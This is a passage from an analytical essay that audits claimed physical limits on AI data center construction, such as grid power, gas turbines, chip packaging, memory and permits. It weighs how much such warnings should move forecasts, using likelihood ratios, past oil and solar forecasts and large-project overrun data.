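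AI companies might still be able to use 100 GW between them, a question Epoch AI examined in its 2025 essay on American power. Twenty sites of 5 GW could draw on different pipelines and grids, and a single training run might be able to use several of them. But suppliers would first have to build new factories, which the gigawatt sites of 2026 did not require. A 10 GW site would be a much better test, since its generators alone would take more than half of GE Vernova's annual output.

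## What the cases share and how far an audit should move a forecast

Physical limits slowed builders in most of the nine cases, but in five of them builders still reached the quantity on time. The table gives the verdicts as of early December 2026.

| Case | Limit named | Date of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Colossus cluster | Grid power for 100,000 chips | July 2024 | Bypassed |
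| Colossus 2 | Usual waits for grid connections and permits | None on record | Bypassed |
| The US grid | Slow connections, no spare capacity at the peak | March 2025 | Outpaced up to 2026, as a claim that AI growth would stop |
| Gas turbines | Wait of six years or more | May 2025 | Bypassed up to 2026 |
| Project Jupiter (Stargate) | Air permit and gas pipeline | June 2026 | Open |
| Data centers due in 2026 | Power, equipment and permits | February 2026 | Open until the year ends |
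| Chip packaging and memory | Factory capacity | July 2023 and December 2025 | Held for packaging, holding so far for memory |
| New nuclear power | Construction time | March 2025 | Held so far for new reactors |
| Gigawatt clusters | Power at a single site | None on record for 1 GW | Bypassed at 1 GW |

Nobody on record said that Colossus 2 or a gigawatt cluster could not be built by a stated date, so those two verdicts apply to an objection that an analyst could have made based on ordinary waiting times.

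### Features that might explain the verdicts

Some limits gave way and others did not. Four features of the cases could explain why.

| Case | Substitute | Suppliers that could expand | Could money buy time? | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Colossus cluster | Rented generators | Several | Yes | County health department, TVA's board |
| Colossus 2 | Rented turbines | Several | Yes | Mississippi's regulator |
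| The US grid | On-site power, cuts at peak times | One utility in each area | A little | Regulators, landowners |
| Gas turbines | Engines, small turbines, fuel cells | Three for large turbines, many for smaller machines | Yes | Air regulators |
| Project Jupiter | None for piped gas | One pipeline company | Not so far | State and federal agencies, courts |
| Data centers due in 2026 | Other sites | Many | Yes, for early orders | Local governments |
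| Packaging and memory | None | One for packaging, three for memory | A little | No one, except for sales to China |
| New nuclear power | Grid and gas power | Few | Not so far | Nuclear regulator |
| Gigawatt clusters | Several smaller sites | As for turbines | Yes, up to about 1 GW | Local and state agencies |

Whether builders had a substitute is the best of the four guides to how an objection fared. xAI ran its first cluster on rented generators, and companies facing a long wait for large turbines ordered engines instead. Chip designers had no substitute for advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory, so they waited. The objection about new reactors only seems to be an exception, because gas power made it less important without making it false.

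Packaging fits less well, because it had no substitute and yet NVIDIA shipped far more chips in 2024 than the published capacity forecasts allowed. TSMC had expanded faster than analysts expected. Project Jupiter also fits imperfectly, since a substitute helps only if it doesn't depend on the missing input. Its developer found a substitute for the turbines, but the fuel cells needed gas from the same unbuilt pipeline.

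The time it takes to add production fits the cases better than the number of suppliers does. Packaging had one main supplier and grew almost fivefold in two years, while large turbines and memory have three suppliers each and both stayed in short supply. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* allows about two years for a major upgrade of a chip factory and four to five for a new one. Having many suppliers still helped with on-site power, since a buyer could try another company instead of waiting for one to expand.

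Money often looks sufficient to overcome power constraints because power is cheap compared with chips. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts generation at about 7% of a data center's cost. Doubling the price of 100 GW of generation from $100 billion to $200 billion would therefore add only about 7% to the total cost. The extra $100 billion would equal about 20 years of the turbine makers' current capital spending, which suggests that AI companies could easily pay for new factories.

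Most payments have moved one buyer ahead of another without adding to supply. Buyers of on-site power now commonly prepay 10% to 15% to hold a place in the queue, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and if one of them drops out, the next in line takes the slot. Customers who offered to fund new memory lines will still wait years for the output. At Jupiter, Oracle's wealth did not get the pipeline approved by its August deadline. Paying shortened the wait mainly when the machine or building already existed and its owner would sell or rent it.

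The power to refuse explains Jupiter's trouble but not what happened at the Susquehanna nuclear plant, where federal regulators rejected Amazon's first contract but the larger contract that replaced it did not need their approval. Mississippi's regulator could have delayed Colossus 2 but told xAI that it did not need a permit.

Refusals have become common. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites a count of some 75 projects, worth an estimated $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. S&P Global reports that the experienced developer QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre plan in Virginia in July after protests and lawsuits.

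Their effect on the national total is harder to find. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found that these mostly covered places with little planned capacity. Maine, which came close to a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. Developers who expect to lose a vote often withdraw and apply in a friendlier county. So a refusal can end a project at one site and barely change the national total, as long as enough other places approve projects. A ban in a state with far more planned capacity, such as Texas, would affect the total more.

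Nine cases are too few to establish a rule with four features, since almost any rule can be made to fit so few. They do suggest that an auditor assessing a single site should focus on whether someone can withhold an input that every available plan needs, and that an auditor assessing the industry should focus on how long suppliers would take to expand.

### How much a warning is worth

A warning says something about a project only if auditors give it more often to late projects than to projects that open on time. The likelihood ratio measures this:

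likelihood ratio = share of late projects flagged ÷ share of on-time projects flagged.

The odds of lateness after a warning are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. In an example with invented numbers, 30 of 100 projects will be late, so the odds before any warning are 30 to 70. Two auditors each flag 80% of the late projects, but the loose auditor also flags 50% of the on-time projects, while the strict one flags only 10% of them.

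| Auditor | Late projects flagged | On-time projects flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance of lateness if flagged | Chance of lateness if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 24 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 1.6 | 24/59 = 41% | 6/41 = 15% |
| Strict | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 8 | 24/31 = 77% | 6/69 = 9% |

Both auditors catch the same number of late projects and differ only in how many false alarms they raise. A warning from the loose auditor raises the chance that a project is late by only 11 percentage points. The same auditor's silence is more informative because it halves the original chance.

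An auditor who flags every project has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the warnings carry no information about any particular site, even if everything the auditor writes about the grid is true. Objections based on national lead times are almost as uninformative, because nearly every large American project faces the same queues. A finding about one site can be much stronger evidence. For example, few projects that open on time still lack a gas supply a few months before opening.

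However, the best evidence tends to come late, and a warning two years ahead, though more useful, is less reliable. The missing chillers at Core Scientific's Texas site made a delay nearly certain, but only two months before the deadline, when a customer had little time to find another site.

The share of projects that usually run late matters as much as the audit, and a forecaster who gets that share wrong can make a larger mistake than one who trusts the wrong auditor. If 26% of projects are late, as Sightline Climate found for 2025, a warning from the strict auditor raises the chance of delay to 74%, and one from the loose auditor raises it to 36%. If 60% are late, the same warnings raise it to 92% and 71%.

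Warnings count separately only if they rest on separate evidence. Two independent warnings from loose auditors would raise a 30% chance to 52%, but one warning reported in two newspapers would raise it only to 41%. Axios, Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) and Denning's column all report Sightline's 2026 forecast, so they count as one piece of evidence.

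As a separate check, SynMax, a firm that analyzes satellite images, found signs of possible delay at about 40% of American AI construction sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied being behind. If the late share in 2026 is 26% again, at least 35% of SynMax's flags would be false alarms.

No firm in these cases has published its false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio. SemiAnalysis lists delays it spotted early, including those at Core Scientific and Nebius. It also counts as a success its forecast that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but it wrote that in June 2026, when the forecast could match only CoreWeave's own target, not an actual result. A useful record would also list the projects that SemiAnalysis expected to be late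 but that opened on time.

### Why the record is hard to score

People remember unusual projects. The first Colossus cluster, built in 122 days, comes up in almost every argument about building speed, while the typical build of one to two years has no famous example. Delays also get attention if the headline is big enough. Ordinary projects that opened a few months late rarely come up, though they would make up most of a fair record.

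Vague objections distort the record in the other direction, because they cannot be proved wrong. Project Syndicate's *Has oil production peaked?* notes that the world is always running out of a finite resource, so the prediction that oil production will peak is "close to a tautology" unless it comes with a date. Similar statements are common about AI. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* says the old assumption that more computing would arrive on schedule and at tolerable power costs "is collapsing," a claim that nothing that happens in 2027 could refute.

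The four "bypassed" verdicts are also closer to one observation than to four. All of them depend on American builders still being able to get small gas generators between 2024 and 2026. Three involve xAI, and two of those concern the same site. Much of the evidence comes from two organizations, SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, so a mistake in either one's methods would affect several verdicts.

Warnings can also change what happens. TSMC's chief executive announced the packaging shortage together with a plan to double capacity. A developer who reads that transformers take up to five years to arrive may order one early and open on time. Someone who checks only the opening date will count that helpful warning as a false alarm. A warning can instead help cause the shortage it predicts by setting off extra orders and speculation.

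Finally, audit results change as people repeat them. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026), a white paper from the University of Oxford's Smith School and the financial firm Marex, reported that only 35% to 50% of announced capacity was arriving on its original schedule, which means 50% to 65% was late. The school's announcement, *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), gave 35% to 50% as the share that was late.

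### Forecasts of oil and solar power

Forecasters have a much longer record with other physical limits.

| Forecast | Forecast figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| M. King Hubbert (1956), peak of US oil output | Late 1960s | Peak in 1970, nearly 20% above his figure |
| Kenneth Deffeyes, peak of world oil output | 24 November 2005 | Output in 2018 nearly 14% above 2005 |
| US Energy Information Administration (1990), solar share of US electricity | Nearly 0.7% in 2010 | 0.07% |
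| US Energy Information Administration (2015), solar share of US electricity | 1.1% in 2040 | 1.3% in 2016 |
| International Energy Agency (2010), world solar capacity | 294 GW in 2030 | Passed by 2016 |

The oil figures come from *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, an IEEE Spectrum column by the energy researcher Vaclav Smil. Smil had opposed the idea of an imminent peak since at least 2006, so he was also defending his own forecast. Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, became famous for predicting the date of the American peak almost correctly. He also expected output to fall as quickly as it had risen, but output in 2000 was 2.3 times his forecast. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing later raised it above the 1970 record, so by the standard used for AI, drillers bypassed the limit Hubbert had named.

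Oil & Gas Journal's *Three world oil forecasts predict peak oil production* made one of the most precise predictions, that by about 2016 it would be "physically impossible" to extract enough oil for demand to grow 1% a year. Growth of 1% a year for 13 years compounds to 13.8%, almost exactly the increase Smil reports between 2005 and 2018.

Official solar forecasts went wrong for a simpler reason. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) raised its starting point each year to match actual installations but kept projecting that yearly installations would stay flat. Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*, the source of the table's solar figures, adds that the IEA did not account for falling costs. The American agency made a similar mistake about costs and also assumed that tax credits would expire on schedule. Analysts who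 treated TSMC's 2023 expansion plan as an upper limit, or who assumed in 2024 that power supply would follow utilities' forecasts, made much the same error.

The errors have run in both directions. The 1990 forecast of American solar power was about ten times too high for 2010. The IEA raised its forecast for new renewable capacity by 76% between 2020 and 2022, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*. But in October 2025 it cut its forecast for 2025 to 2030 by 5%, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Resilience's *Previous long-term government, industry oil forecasts badly overestimated supply* argues that official oil forecasts were too optimistic even while the peak-oil forecasts were too gloomy.

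The oil and solar forecasts are also famous because they were so wrong, which makes them a biased sample. A review of every edition of the IEA's main outlook from 1993 to 2022 avoids that problem. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland summarize it in pv magazine. The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but it greatly underestimated solar power.

### How often large projects miss their dates

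Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has the opposite kind of evidence, about promises that were too optimistic. In a Next Big Idea Club summary of his book with Dan Gardner, he reports that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits.

Writers often subtract the second figure from 100%, as strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* does, and report that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. That isn't the share that finish late, because it can include projects that were on time but over budget. At most 52% of projects can have been in that group, and another 8.5% met both targets. At most about 61% were therefore on time, so at least 39% were late.

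Data centers seem to do slightly better. On Sightline's count for 2025, 36% were late or had quietly changed dates.

Researchers at Boston University examined 662 energy projects in 83 countries. Hurley, writing for the university, reports that the average project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer. Projects above 1,561 MW had a much higher risk of rising costs, and Jupiter's planned 2.45 GW power plant is well above that size. But solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or under budget. A new American transmission line can take ten years and still be on time if its planners allowed ten years. Studies of overruns measure only the gap between the plan and the result, while a builder waiting for power cares about the length of the wait.

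Nuclear plants had the largest average cost overrun in the Boston study, at 102.5%. Flyvbjerg's book, as excerpted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, gives 120%, with schedules running 65% longer than planned. The Vogtle reactors in Georgia ran about 129% over their original budget, which is close to the average and weakens the argument that the next American plant will avoid Vogtle's problems. Adding 65% to the six years CSIS allows for a large reactor gives almost ten years.

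Averages can also hide a few extreme overruns. Among information technology (IT) projects, 18% ran more than 50% over budget, and those overran by 447% on average. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues found that extreme overruns were a bigger risk in IT than in any of the 22 other types of project they compared. It isn't clear how far this applies to AI data centers, which combine an ordinary building, a power plant and a very large computer. The delay a forecaster expects will range from none, if they class such a site with solar farms, to years, if they class it with nuclear plants.

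### Two readings of the record

One argument for giving audits little weight is that analysts tend to list the routes they know about. Epoch AI argues that few had reason to look for unusual ones before AI demand surged. Suppliers have since begun to expand. Siemens planned to raise its yearly gas turbine output from 17 GW in 2024 to more than 30 GW by 2028, and Mitsubishi planned to double its own in two years. The largest AI sites have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's overview of AI data centers. On this view, an audit mostly reflects how much effort builders have made so far, and a company that can earn billions of dollars by getting power early will make more of an effort.

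This reading explains the past two years well, but some of the workarounds, such as xAI's empty buildings and rented turbines, used up spare supply. It also assumes that all companies will adopt workarounds, and few had yet done so. Latitude Media reports that only 3% of the data centers due in 2026 planned to rely entirely on on-site power, and that a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get electricity.

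The first argument for giving audits more weight is that projects miss their dates. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 526 of 583 data center projects announced in 2025, or 90%, had not reached construction. Oracle moved several of its OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028. Ansar and colleagues advise anyone who models AI's demand for power or metals to include scenarios in which 40% to 60% of announced capacity arrives two to three years late.

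These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A project due in 2029 isn't late just because construction hasn't started a year after its announcement. Ansar and colleagues give a range of 35% to 50%, but in the four markets they compare, builders delivered 38% to 70% of expected capacity, which is mostly above that range. For North America, they divide the capacity that opened in 2024 by the amount under construction, some of which was presumably due later.

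The 38% in the Asian row is one year's additions divided by the average yearly growth in a projection to 2030. Yearly additions usually start below their average. If Asian capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 32 GW to 57 GW over six years, it would add about 3.2 GW in the first year instead of 4.2 GW, and the 1.6 GW delivered would be half of that. About two-thirds of the projects on Sightline's list that were due worldwide in 2025 opened on time. The claim that most promised dates slip is true of announcements, but not of these projects.

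It is less clear what causes the delays. In April 2026 Ansar and colleagues wrote that the binding constraint was "the real-world build rate". In July, Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* quoted Ansar as saying that "the key risk is not power or supply chain" but people's bias toward poor estimates. He co-founded Foresight, which sells scheduling software to data center builders, so he has a commercial reason to stress estimation. But the two statements are compatible, because a site can wait two years for a transformer and still open on time if its schedule allowed for the wait.

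If optimism causes most delays, a forecaster can correct for much of it by checking how far similar projects slipped past their promised dates, without auditing any turbines or transformers. A constraint audit is worth the extra work only if it identifies which projects will be late, and evidence about a specific site does that far better than evidence of a national shortage.

Forecasts of the total need even more care, because many of them extend a past trend. The power of the largest AI site doubled every ten months even though permits, late equipment and slow utilities held up many projects. The trend already reflects those ordinary delays, so subtracting them would count them twice. An audit should lower such a forecast only if it identifies a limit that was absent or weaker while the trend formed. Turbine slots that are full past 2030 and memory factories that cannot open before 2028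 may qualify. The long wait for a grid connection in Virginia was mostly already present while the trend formed.

### What a better audit would state

AI auditors could copy reference class forecasting, a method British transport planners have used since 2004. A planner collects finished projects of the same kind, works out how far each one missed its plan, and uses the spread to judge the new project. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives an example in which 40% of projects ran at most 10% over budget and 80% ran at most 32% over, so a planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of an overrun adds 32% to the budget. For rail projects, even a planner who accepts a 50% risk has to add 40%.

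An audit of a data center could state its dates in the same way, for example as an even chance of opening within four months of the promised date and a 20% chance of opening more than a year late. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis gave a single year, 2029, for Project Jupiter and soon dropped it. A range such as "2027 to 2029, depending mainly on federal approval of the pipeline" would have been better, because it would have covered the later estimate and customers would have known what to watch.

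Epoch AI's essay on lead times comes closer to this standard. It allows one to three years for a data center of roughly a gigawatt. Colossus 2 came close to that size in 15 months, and Abilene should take a little over two years from the start of its first buildings. The essay predicts a slowdown instead of a halt, and estimates that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Epoch AI says the effect could be smaller. Chip sales had not clearly slowed by mid-2026, but readers can check the prediction as the dates approach.

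Besides a range of dates, an audit should list the routes it considered and what they have in common. Take an invented site with three possible sources of power. The grid has a 10% chance of being ready in time. Gas engines and fuel cells both need a new pipeline, which has a 65% chance. If the gas arrives, the engines have a 90% chance of being ready and the fuel cells 80%, which makes each complete route 58.5% and 52% likely. An auditor who treated the three routes as independent would calculate

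1 − 0.90 × 0.415 × 0.48 = 82%.

But the two gas routes fail together if the pipeline is late. The chance that at least one of them works is 0.65 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.20) = 63.7%, so the correct figure for the site is

1 − 0.90 × 0.363 = 67%.

With only the engines and the grid, the chance would be 63%. Adding the fuel cells raises it very little, because the site's main risk is the pipeline. An auditor who left out both the engines and the fuel cells would put the chance at 10%. That kind of omission is the mistake behind most of the "bypassed" verdicts.

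The odds for one site are also a poor guide to the odds for the total. Suppose a forecast depends on 1.5 GW of new capacity by a certain date, and ten builders each have a 300 MW site with a 60% chance of being ready. If the delays are independent, the chance that all ten sites will be on time is less than 1%, but the chance that at least five will be, which is enough for the forecast, is 83%. An auditor could correctly warn that each site has a 40% chance of being late and that some delay is almost certain, and the forecast would still be likely to come true.

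That reassurance no longer holds if the sites share a risk. If all ten depend on the same transformer factory, and its output determines whether they all open on time or all open late, the chance of reaching 1.5 GW falls to 60%. Local refusals and installation mistakes are mostly separate risks, so they tend to average out across many sites. A shortage of memory or turbine blades affects many builders at once, so an audit of the total should focus mostly on those shared risks.
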